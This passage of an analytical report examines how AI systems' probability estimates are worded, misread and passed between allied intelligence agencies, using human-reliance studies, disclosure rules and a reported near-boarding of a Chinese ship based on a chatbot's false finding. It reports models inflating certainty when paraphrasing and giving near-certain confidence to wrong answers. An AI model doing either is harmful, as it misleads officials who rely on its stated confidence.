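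An intelligence report on one port probably resembles a radiology report more than a scientific abstract, because it covers a particular case that the model has not seen in training and contains many hedges. That suggests a single rewrite would make fairly few changes. But repeated rewriting did the most harm to radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, each made from the last. An estimate could be rewritten three times as it goes from a national assessment to an ally's summary, then to a joint paper and a minister's brief.

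Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced changes from 51% to 40% in scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% in newspaper versions. The instruction about certainty mostly offset increases in certainty with decreases, which would improve an agency's average but not the particular sentence an official reads. Making the models always choose their most probable next word, a common way to get repeatable output, made the distortion worse.

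Belem and colleagues asked the models for their opinions of the scientific claims and found no meaningful link between a model's agreement with a claim and a rise in the claim's certainty. But in the 2024 experiments, models' beliefs strongly affected how they read a probability word. The two tasks differ, and current models may have improved, but an agency can't assume that a model will exaggerate only the claims it believes.

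Translation is less well studied. Belem and colleagues worked only in English, and the earlier experiments they cite on repeated machine translation checked whether facts and meaning survived, not how certain the text sounded. Terranova and colleagues collected phrases that GPT-5 mini had written in several languages to express the same four levels of confidence, from lowest to high. Averaged over the levels, the probability ranges that native speakers gave these phrases centred on 58% in Italian, 50% in English and French, 49% in German and 47% in Japanese. This evidence is indirect and weak, because the phrases were not translations of one another and each language had at most ten readers. But it suggests that an Italian version of an English report could seem several percentage points more confident even if every word were translated correctly.

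### The port estimate between two models

Suppose a model gives a 0.42 probability that the port will close within 90 days but reports it as one probability word. An ally's official and the ally's model both read the report. No study has published which word a current model chooses for 42%, so the first column of the table is an assumption. The added Brier score is the squared difference between 0.42 and the probability the reader infers from the word, the same calculation used for misread words.

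| Word (assumed) | Reader | Figure recovered | Where the figure comes from | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" | model | 51% | average of 19 models | 0.008 |
| "possible" | person | 37% | pooled human studies | 0.003 |
| "unlikely" | model | 34% | assumed, 5 points above people | 0.006 |
| "unlikely" | person | 29% | volunteers of Wintle and colleagues | 0.017 |
| its own choice | the same model, GPT-5.5 | within about 4.5 points | average round-trip error | 0.002 |

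The 5 points in the third row are about half of the 11-point gap between models and people in the total for "likely" and "unlikely". If that split is roughly right, the ally's model would recover the estimate more accurately than the official would, because the model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to words happens to offset the low reading of "unlikely".

The official takes "possible" to mean that closure is less likely than not, while the model treats it as slightly more likely than not. If the official asks the model for a summary in numbers, the originating agency may therefore seem to have raised its estimate. A model that already rated closure as very likely or very unlikely could give a number further from 51%. If we assume that the 49.5-point gap for "possible" in the 2024 study applies here and is centred on 51%, a model that rated closure as unlikely would convert the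 word to 26%, and one that rated it as likely would convert it to 76%.

Rewriting can push the same estimate in opposite directions. If an American report describes a 0.42 chance that a port will close as "unlikely", a more certain version would say the port will stay open. A British report would call the same estimate a "realistic possibility", which could be strengthened to say that closure is expected. If models treated intelligence reports as they treated academic abstracts, which is another assumption, each summary would strengthen between 11 and 23% of its claims. The two allies would sometimes end up further apart than their official terms had put them.

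## Experiments on people reading a machine's stated confidence

In the experiments on probability words, readers had no reason to think that a machine had made the judgement. An allied official who receives an estimate from an AI decision aid may know that a machine made it, and can then make two kinds of error. The official may misread the probability, for example by taking "unlikely" to mean 29% when the model gave 42%. Or the official may read 42% correctly but give it too much or too little weight beside everything else they know. Better wording can correct only the misreading.

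### Misreading and misweighting

A simple formula separates the two errors. If *r* is the official's own estimate before reading the report, *m* is what the official takes the model's estimate to be, and *w* is the weight they give it, from 0 to 1, then the official's new estimate is (1 − *w*)*r* + *wm*.

Suppose also that the official starts at 10%, because major ports rarely close, and that the model's record justifies a weight of 0.5. An official who makes no mistakes ends up at 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.26. The table shows four other officials who also start at 10%. The last column treats 0.26 as the true probability.

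| Official | Model's estimate as read | Weight | New estimate | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads "unlikely" | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.004 |
| Nearly ignores the machine | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.132 | 0.016 |
| Defers to the machine | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.026 |
| Misreads "realistic possibility" and gives it too little weight | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0 |

With these invented weights, misweighting causes more error than misreading. In the last row the two errors cancel out, so if the agency replaced the phrase with "42%", this official would end up at 0.20 and be less accurate.

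An experimenter could measure how much weight people give a machine's stated confidence by asking for their own estimate before and after they read it, and for the probability they think it expresses. None of the experiments below asked all three questions. Most recorded only whether people followed the advice, which depends on both how they interpreted the stated confidence and how much weight they gave it.

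### What people infer from a model's answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring only how people read a machine's stated confidence. In it, 301 American adults saw either answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to academic multiple-choice questions or answers from a GPT-4o model to trivia questions. For each of 40 answers, participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

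The first 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and these readers' estimates each separated right answers from wrong ones (a score of 0.5 is chance level).

| Model and questions | Discrimination of internal confidence | Discrimination of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
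| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their own reliability, but little of it reached the readers. Readers also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Readers would probably overestimate accuracy less on easier questions.

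The other 179 people read explanations that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates rose with each step, so people can follow such wording. But longer explanations also raised their estimates, whatever the wording. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and the level of certainty. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest). If one ally's model supports its port estimate with a paragraph and another's with a sentence, an official may therefore trust the first more for no good reason.

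Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models. This was a simulation on existing answers, and nobody used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

People understood the model's confidence better when the wording matched it, but they did not make better decisions. Those who saw the multiple-choice questions also chose an answer, and their accuracy did not improve with the matched wording. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The researchers' explanation is that participants could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to find a better one.

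For an official deciding about a port, whether to reroute tankers depends on how large the risk is, and a more accurate sense of that risk can change the decision even if the official has no rival estimate. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about such choices. It is more relevant to an allied analyst who must decide whether the machine is right without any of the documents it used.

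### Acting on a confident phrase

In other experiments, people say whether they would rely on the answer instead of estimating a probability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this with trivia answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
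| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the steep rise is not. People relied on "most likely" almost as often as on "I'm sure", although the phrases imply quite different chances of error. Choosing whether to use an answer turns a probability into a yes or no, so small differences in wording can have large effects near the point where people change their minds.

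Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether language affects how much people rely on an AI system's replies. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, with self-reported advanced proficiency. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the start of the AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

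The researchers calculated what they call overreliance risk by multiplying the share of people who relied on strongly worded replies by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong in a separate test.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
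| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column applies only to strongly worded answers, which were 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English and 53% in German. Strongly worded errors that people relied on would therefore make up about 3% of all answers in English and 5% in German. In Japanese, 59% of the model's answers were weakly worded, so the figure would be at most 4.8%. The weaker wording did not protect Japanese readers, because people were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

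It is also debatable whether these people relied too much. The strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on only 66% of such answers. Whether it is sensible to look up every answer depends on how much effort that takes, so a reliance rate alone can't show that people relied too much.

The comparison between languages is more useful because the same people answered in both languages. German speakers relied less on strong wording in German than in English, while for French the difference was small. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers gave strongly confident phrases lower probabilities than readers of the other six languages did, yet the Japanese speakers in the bilingual study were the most willing to rely on such phrases. This suggests that some of the variation comes from how much weight people give a probability, as well as from the probability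 they think a phrase expresses. However, the two studies used different people and phrases, and Terranova and colleagues had only nine Japanese readers. If the pattern is real, a glossary that corrected the probabilities in a Japanese translation would not make its readers act as English readers do.

People also follow unreliable confidence labels. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten puzzles.

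The label pointed the right way in eight cases, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. After the advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these puzzles, but by only 2 points on the seven where the label pointed the wrong way. People were especially reluctant to accept low-confidence advice. The study's index of conservatism compares how often people rejected right advice with how often they accepted it, and a value above 1 means rejection was more common. The index was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice.

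The researchers conclude that calibrated confidence improves decisions. Their design supports a narrower claim, that people give confidence labels a lot of weight before they have any evidence that the labels are informative. Every participant saw calibrated and miscalibrated labels mixed together, and anyone who followed them would have been misled in almost half of the 15 cases labelled high or low confidence. An agency that attaches "low confidence" to a correct estimate should expect many readers to discard the estimate.

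Some measures show a weaker response. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 5.9 when the AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the system's verdict or the reasons for its uncertainty had no detectable effect on these ratings. British and American rules both require an explanation of uncertainty, and this result is a reason to test whether readers use it.

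### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on it less than warranted. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both in a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

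Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

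The researchers estimated how often people changed their answer after advice from an algorithm, at different levels of experience with AI.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a beginner's error. In their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more use it sensibly. The evidence is weakest at the right-hand end of the curve, where there were few respondents. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a combined index that reached about 0.9. Changing an answer less often also does not show that someone is using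 advice well, since the advice may be wrong. Some separate evidence does suggest better use. Among people who did badly in practice rounds, accuracy after advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their experience with AI increased.

The effect of the adviser's description may matter more to an agency than the curve. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer, and the effect for the human analyst was 1.6 points. People who trusted AI less than average paid little attention to the description. A note that a model's estimates have a good record may therefore have little effect on a sceptical ally.

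Despite its size, the study cannot show how readers in allied countries, such as Britain and France, differ in how much weight they give a machine's advice. Its regressions control for country so that national differences do not distort the other results, but it does not report how often people in each country followed the advice.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university.

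In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, so the rates are roughly twice as high if only those with wrong advice are counted. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex, the researchers estimated these higher rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

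Cadets also responded more than the public to the survey's description of how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. This is encouraging for an agency that wants readers to weigh an estimate by the adviser's record instead of by whether the adviser is a machine.

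The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and treats this as algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because the number of rounds behind it matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not only those in which the AI contradicted the participant. It may therefore include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task did not change, but it could still explain part of the difference. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77% correct compared with the public's 52%, though the adjustment allows for this. They volunteered in return for a small course bonus, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey.

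Cadets are closer to the people who would read an ally's assessment, but they are students with little experience of command. Kahn and colleagues summarise earlier work by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that some military samples trusted AI in theory but had conservative views on its use and oversight. Those attitudes don't show what an officer does with a particular estimate. Kahn and colleagues describe their own results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. There appears to be no comparable evidence on serving intelligence analysts or the officials who read their reports.

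### The same "likely" from a machine and from an analyst

No published experiment appears to have asked people what number they think the same probability word means when a machine uses it and when an analyst does. The closest evidence is about how confident a machine seems when it gives no probability.

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven preregistered experiments with 506 people in total. Participants watched human and AI agents make choices, mostly about what was in an image, and rated how confident each agent seemed. They rated the AI agents as more confident even when both behaved identically. The effect also appeared with general-knowledge questions but was weaker for more subjective decisions, such as identifying an emotion. The researchers changed what participants believed about an agent's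 abilities and showed that the effect comes from prior beliefs about how capable AI is.

If the same belief affects how people read probability words, an official would take "likely" from a machine to mean a higher probability than "likely" from an analyst. This is an extrapolation, because an explicit probability word leaves less room for guesswork than silent behaviour does. Forecasting whether a government will close a port is also closer to the subjective tasks, where the effect shrank.

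People can think a machine is confident without trusting it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people read comments, some with faulty reasoning, that were labelled as coming from a human, an AI system or a mixture of the two. Among the 415 participants who remembered their label correctly, trust ratings averaged 3.69 for comments labelled human, 2.88 for comments labelled AI and 2.71 in a control group. The human label raised trust, but there was no sign that the AI label lowered it, since the difference between the AI and control groups could be chance. The labels did not change how confident people were in their own judgements of the reasoning.

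Given these results, an official might read more certainty into a machine's "likely" than into an analyst's, but give the machine's less weight. The two errors would partly cancel out, as in the last row of the first table. But the experiments measured different things in different people, so they don't show that both errors occur in the same person.

There seems to be no direct test of whether readers trust a machine's 42% more than an analyst's 42% because they assume the machine's figure comes from measurement. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* offers a hint, using people's preferences between fonts to detect associations they might not state openly. People associated probability words with events that affect living things. They associated numbers with events that affect inanimate objects in a study that wrote the numbers in Chinese characters, but not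 in an earlier one that used Arabic numerals. Readers who make this association might find a number more natural from a machine than from a person, but the studies concern what an event affects, not who forecasts it.

Readers cannot tell from a percentage alone how it was produced. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people can derive numerical probabilities from formal calculation or simply attach them to a judgement. If a report gives the source as "AI system", one official could treat a model's 0.42 as a measurement and another could dismiss it as a guess, even though both read it as exactly 42%.

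## Interviews, rules and incidents from agencies that use AI

An agency that uses AI decides how much to tell its readers about a machine's estimate. It can attach a figure, a rating, a notice that AI was involved, or nothing. This section covers a British study of what officials say they want, an American directive on what recipients must be told, and a CIA speech and a false report about a Chinese ship, which give some idea of what happens in practice.

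### What British officials asked for

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how assessors should present findings to senior decision-makers when those findings rest partly or wholly on AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, an assessment body at the centre of the UK government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated threat to an election. The evidence included invented output from a plausible classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

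The 16 officials examined the AI findings much more closely than other intelligence. None was comfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could inspect, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. An AI finding was enough for them to start an investigation but not, on its own, to take high-stakes action. A forecast that a port will close depends on why a government might close it, so these officials would probably have trusted a machine's 0.42 probability of closure less than a machine's report that the port had already closed.

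Participants disagreed about how much they needed to know about the AI system. A minority asked how it had been used before, how it had scored in evaluations and how its developers had trained it. Participants with technical knowledge led the conversation, and others were left out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

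Study participants generally thought that most finished assessments need only state that AI was used, reasoning that the analyst has already considered the model's error rates before choosing the words. One interviewee argued that reading a report shouldn't take any skill. But an official who sees only the analyst's conclusion can't tell how much of it came from the model, and the officials in the exercise wanted to know.

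Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report to satisfy both groups, with a main text that non-specialists can read and technical details available on request, perhaps in an annex. For the port, the main text could give the likelihood and the confidence rating. The annex could give the model's Brier score, the number of forecasts behind it, and how many of them concerned ports or blockades. An ally would need the annex at least as much as a domestic reader, because it has no colleagues nearby to ask.

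The exercise is modest evidence. Participants knew researchers were watching, which the researchers acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. No second group received the same findings from a human analyst, so the extra scrutiny is relative to usual practice. The work took place in 2023 and early 2024, before the large improvements in AI forecasting, and attitudes may have changed since.

The researchers expect decision-makers to demand less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and suggest that special briefings may eventually be unnecessary. But familiarity doesn't show that a model is accurate. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with some experience of AI were the most willing to follow an algorithm. A long record of scored estimates would be a better reason to drop the briefings.

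The study excluded intelligence that allies share with the UK. Hughes and colleagues list communicating uncertainty in such intelligence as a topic for future research, along with adversaries' attempts to tamper with the models.

### Reducing a model's record to one rating

The study also proposes a way to turn technical measurements into something an official can use. An analyst would use figures such as the model's error rates, along with the origin of its training data, to judge the model's accuracy and historic consistency. The analyst would then combine these two judgements into a single rating called "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the probability word and write the statement of analytic confidence.

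One of the starting figures is precision, the share of a model's flagged items that are flagged correctly. Precision depends on how common the items being sought are, so a figure from a test can be badly wrong in use. Suppose a model checks ships' manifests for weapons components, and flags 95% of the manifests that list them and 5% of those that do not.

| | Test set | Ships at sea |
|---|---|---|
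| Manifests checked | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Manifests that list components | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 475 | 95 |
| False flags | 25 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |

The model has the same error rates in both columns. An analyst who rated it from the test set would give it high statistical confidence, even though about 98 of every 100 flags at sea would be false. To avoid this, the analyst has to rate the model on material with a realistic mix of cases, or adjust for how rare true cases are before choosing a probability word.

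The proposal also lets one rating affect two separate judgements. Suppose the model that gave 0.42 for the port has a poor record. An assessor might lower the likelihood from "realistic possibility" to "unlikely" because of that record, and rate analytic confidence as low for the same reason. The reader would then mistake one weakness for two. It would be cleaner to use the record only to correct the likelihood, and to base the confidence rating on the sources and the subject.

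The name "statistical confidence" could also confuse an ally. "Confidence" already has different meanings in an agency's rating and a model's answer, and this would add a third. A reader trained in statistics might take "high statistical confidence" to mean a 95% confidence interval, though nobody has calculated one.

A model's record also goes out of date. The study cites earlier research in which models' performance degraded over time in 91% of cases, as the data they were used on drifted away from their training data. Errors can also build up when one model's output becomes another's input. The researchers describe a loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next, then assigns higher confidence to its predictions on the resulting biased data. Something similar could happen between allies if a British model used a report drafted by an American model, and the American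 model then used the British assessment as a second opinion.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations, which cover three needs:

- *Common language and layers*: PHIA should write guidance with standard terms for AI-related limitations and a threshold for telling readers that AI was used, and assessors should provide technical detail in a separate layer.
- *Training and briefings*: analysts should have their training needs reviewed, decision-makers should be offered basic briefings on AI, and experts should offer a short briefing just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI findings.
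- *Accreditation*: a formal programme should set minimum requirements for the systems, with each organisation testing a system on its own problems.

The UK government had no formally agreed technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems when the study appeared. If the UK and the US accredited models against the same tests, a British reader could interpret an American model's rating without seeing the model.

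Briefings may do less than the researchers hope. The researchers cite evidence given to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled with terms, statistics and graphs, although he had access to the government's scientific advisers throughout. This suggests that a minister who cannot use a model's error rates may still struggle after a ten-minute explanation, which is a reason to correct the estimate before it reaches the minister.

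### The American notice

In the United States, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 505, requires intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may leave out the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.

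The rule requires a notice but no figure for accuracy or confidence. The notice may change the weight an official gives the model in the formula for combining its estimate with their own, but it doesn't indicate what that weight should be. A watermark on the port estimate would look the same whether the model had forecast more accurately than the agency's analysts over 2,000 forecasts or had never been scored.

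The paragraph sets no threshold for "substantially". An analyst might ask a model for the chance that a port will close, receive 0.42, and write "unlikely" after an hour of independent work that led to the same answer. Two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether the model substantially influenced that sentence, and so label it differently. An ally therefore can't take a missing notice as proof that no model was involved.

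The exemption for sources and methods is likely to matter more abroad than at home, since agencies have more to hide from foreigners, even friendly ones. Apart from its provisions on risk management, the directive also does not apply to free, publicly available AI that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as the public. The rule on notices would therefore not cover an analyst who asked a free public chatbot an unclassified question, even if the chatbot supplied the whole estimate.

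Other parts of the directive provide for information that would help a reader judge a model. The table shows who is meant to receive this information.

| Information | Whom the directive names |
|---|---|
| Notice that AI produced or substantially influenced the data | Recipients of the data, with exceptions |
| Entry in a central registry of models | American intelligence agencies |
| Results of regular audits of performance | Staff of American intelligence agencies |
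| Warning of changes that could significantly disrupt another agency's work | ODNI's chief AI officer, who may pass it on to other American agencies |

An American official who doubted the 0.42 could find out which model produced it and perhaps ask for the audit, but an allied official would have only the notice, if there was one. ODNI's chief AI officer is supposed to make AI work with foreign partners' systems as far as possible, and to help share AI with them where policy allows. An ally that received the model could score it on questions the ally chose, which would be far more useful than a watermark.

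Classification could stop the estimate from reaching an ally. If a model might reveal classified data that it has been exposed to, its output by default takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of that data. One American control marking forbids release to any foreigner. A port estimate based entirely on newspapers could therefore be unreleasable by default because the model had also been exposed to one restricted report on another subject. Staff may apply different markings where the classification guidance warrants it, so sharing the 0.42 requires someone to decide that it is safe. The quickest safe course may be for an analyst to write a new sentence that says only "unlikely", which would omit the number and perhaps the notice.

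The directive also requires agencies to keep the link between a model's inputs and outputs traceable, to the extent practicable. This could help agencies detect circular reporting. If British and American agencies could each list the documents behind their estimates, even by reference number, they could see whether they agreed because both had relied on the same intercept. However, the requirement applies only within American systems, and source lists are among the things agencies are least willing to share abroad.

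An ODNI directive keeps people responsible for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's recommendations. Where relevant, AI systems must also let analysts follow the existing standards for likelihood words and sourcing. The directive thus applies rules written for human judgements to AI estimates. A separate sourcing standard, ICS 206-01 of December 2024, covers how analysts cite AI tools.

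### A model that drafts and checks

In a speech on April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said he expected the agency's analysis software to include AI "coworkers" in the coming years and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

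Ellis said that the assistants would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. Drafting a key judgement is hard to separate from that thinking because the key judgement contains the probability word. An analyst who starts from a draft containing "unlikely" has already received an estimate, and may anchor on it and adjust it too little in response to later evidence. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this risk with an early AI report of an imminent attack, which continues to influence decision-makers after human analysts have judged the danger to be lower.

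Checking drafts against standards is a more promising job for software. It can easily check whether a draft uses an official term, puts a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, or mixes the "likely" and "probable" rows. If the former analyst who wrote for The Cipher Brief is right that very few assessments use the official framework, these checks alone would make American reports easier for allies to read. But software can't determine from the draft whether a term fits the evidence, so a draft could pass every check and still call something with an 80% chance "unlikely".

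When an AI assistant edits a text for clarity, it may change how certain the text sounds, and these checks would miss the change. Belem and colleagues found that models often do this when they reword text. If an assistant changed "likely" to "very likely" because the sentence read better, the new version would follow the rules as well as the old one.

Ellis also said that the CIA would use several suppliers, so that no single company's decisions could constrain it. Earlier in 2026 the US government had ordered its agencies to phase out Anthropic's products after a dispute over restrictions on their use, and the company challenged the order in court. Using several suppliers protects the agency's operations but makes its probabilities harder to interpret, because a correction fitted to one model may not suit its replacement. An ally that had learned how to read the CIA's machine estimates might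 have to start again after a change of supplier, and might not know that the supplier had changed.

Defense One's account of the speech omits the subject of the first AI-generated report and how that report treated uncertainty. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the report contained a forecast like the port estimate or only summarized collected facts.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the sequence of events in some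 detail.

An analyst in US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN the report was "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

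Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) mentions any probability word, percentage or confidence rating in the intelligence report. This is weak evidence that the report had none, since a journalist might leave out such a detail. If the report used a format for passing on collected information rather than assessments, it may have had no place to state a likelihood.

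Readers also seem not to have been told that AI had helped to generate the report. According to the passages of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials discovered this only when they dug deeper, just before the planned operation. It is unclear whether ODNI's directive applied, because it covers the intelligence community and the analyst worked for a military command. The exemption for free public chatbots probably wouldn't have applied, because this chatbot had used signals intelligence. CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

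Stating a likelihood might have prompted the check earlier. With the invented error rates from the manifest example, a flag on one ship means a 1.9% chance that it carries weapons components. Suppose the analyst also had an independent intercept that was 50 times as likely to exist if the cargo was real as if it was not. The odds would rise from 95:4,995 to 4,750:4,995, or a probability of about 49%. An honest report would then have said "roughly even chance", which would give a commander a clear reason to ask for the manifest before boarding a Chinese ship.

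That figure would have had to come from the chatbot's record on similar questions, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone kept one. The chatbot's stated confidence would have been a poor source, because a model can give near-certain confidence ratings to wrong answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the tests by Sánchez. If the analyst had asked for a number and received "98%", printing it could still have made the report more persuasive.

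The officials caught the error by checking the source material, which a reader in an allied navy usually could not have done. The ally would have received the finished report in a familiar format. If its own analysts had then repeated the claim in a second report, the conclusion about the cargo would have seemed to have two sources.

After CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the episode and a separate strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on outdated map data. The material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. An investigation could obtain the wording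 of the ship report, including any statement of likelihood.

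## Methods for keeping a probability intact between agencies

No agency appears to have published a method for passing an AI system's probability estimate to an ally, but researchers have tested parts of such a method. They have translated probability words between people's vocabularies, corrected overconfident estimates, and measured how much evidence the agreement of two models provides. None of these tests involved passing a real estimate between two agencies.

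### Translating between vocabularies

To translate an ally's "likely", an agency has to know which probabilities the writer would use the word for. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) showed how to measure this with a curve for each term, called a membership function, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the term does not fit at all) to 1 (the term fits perfectly). People looked at spinners with part of the area marked off and judged which of two spinners a term described better, and by how much. The resulting curves predicted the same people's choices between two terms for one spinner. The curves differed a lot from person to person, but each person's were stable, so software can correct for the differences.

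Budescu and Karelitz (2003), in *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, used such curves to build a translator. For each phrase a forecaster uses, it picks the phrase in the reader's vocabulary with the closest curve, measured by the total area between the two curves or the distance between their peaks. In four experiments, 128 students chose their own phrases, rated how well each one fitted eleven probabilities, and judged the chance that a dart would land in the shaded part of a circle. The table shows how often two people gave the same answer for the same circle.

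| Experiment | Own phrases, untranslated | Phrases translated by area between curves | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 35% | 40% |
| 4 (several languages) | 6% | 34% | 40% |

*You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (Karelitz and Budescu, 2004) reported that converting phrases significantly reduced communication errors in every case studied. Conversion closed more than half of the gap between phrases and numbers in every experiment. Numbers still did best, even though people chose from 21 numbers and at most 11 phrases, which should have made exact matches harder with numbers. The participants in the fourth experiment were native speakers of French, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish, and the first column for that experiment shows how often they agreed after translating their own phrases into English. Matching curves worked about as well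 across languages as within English.

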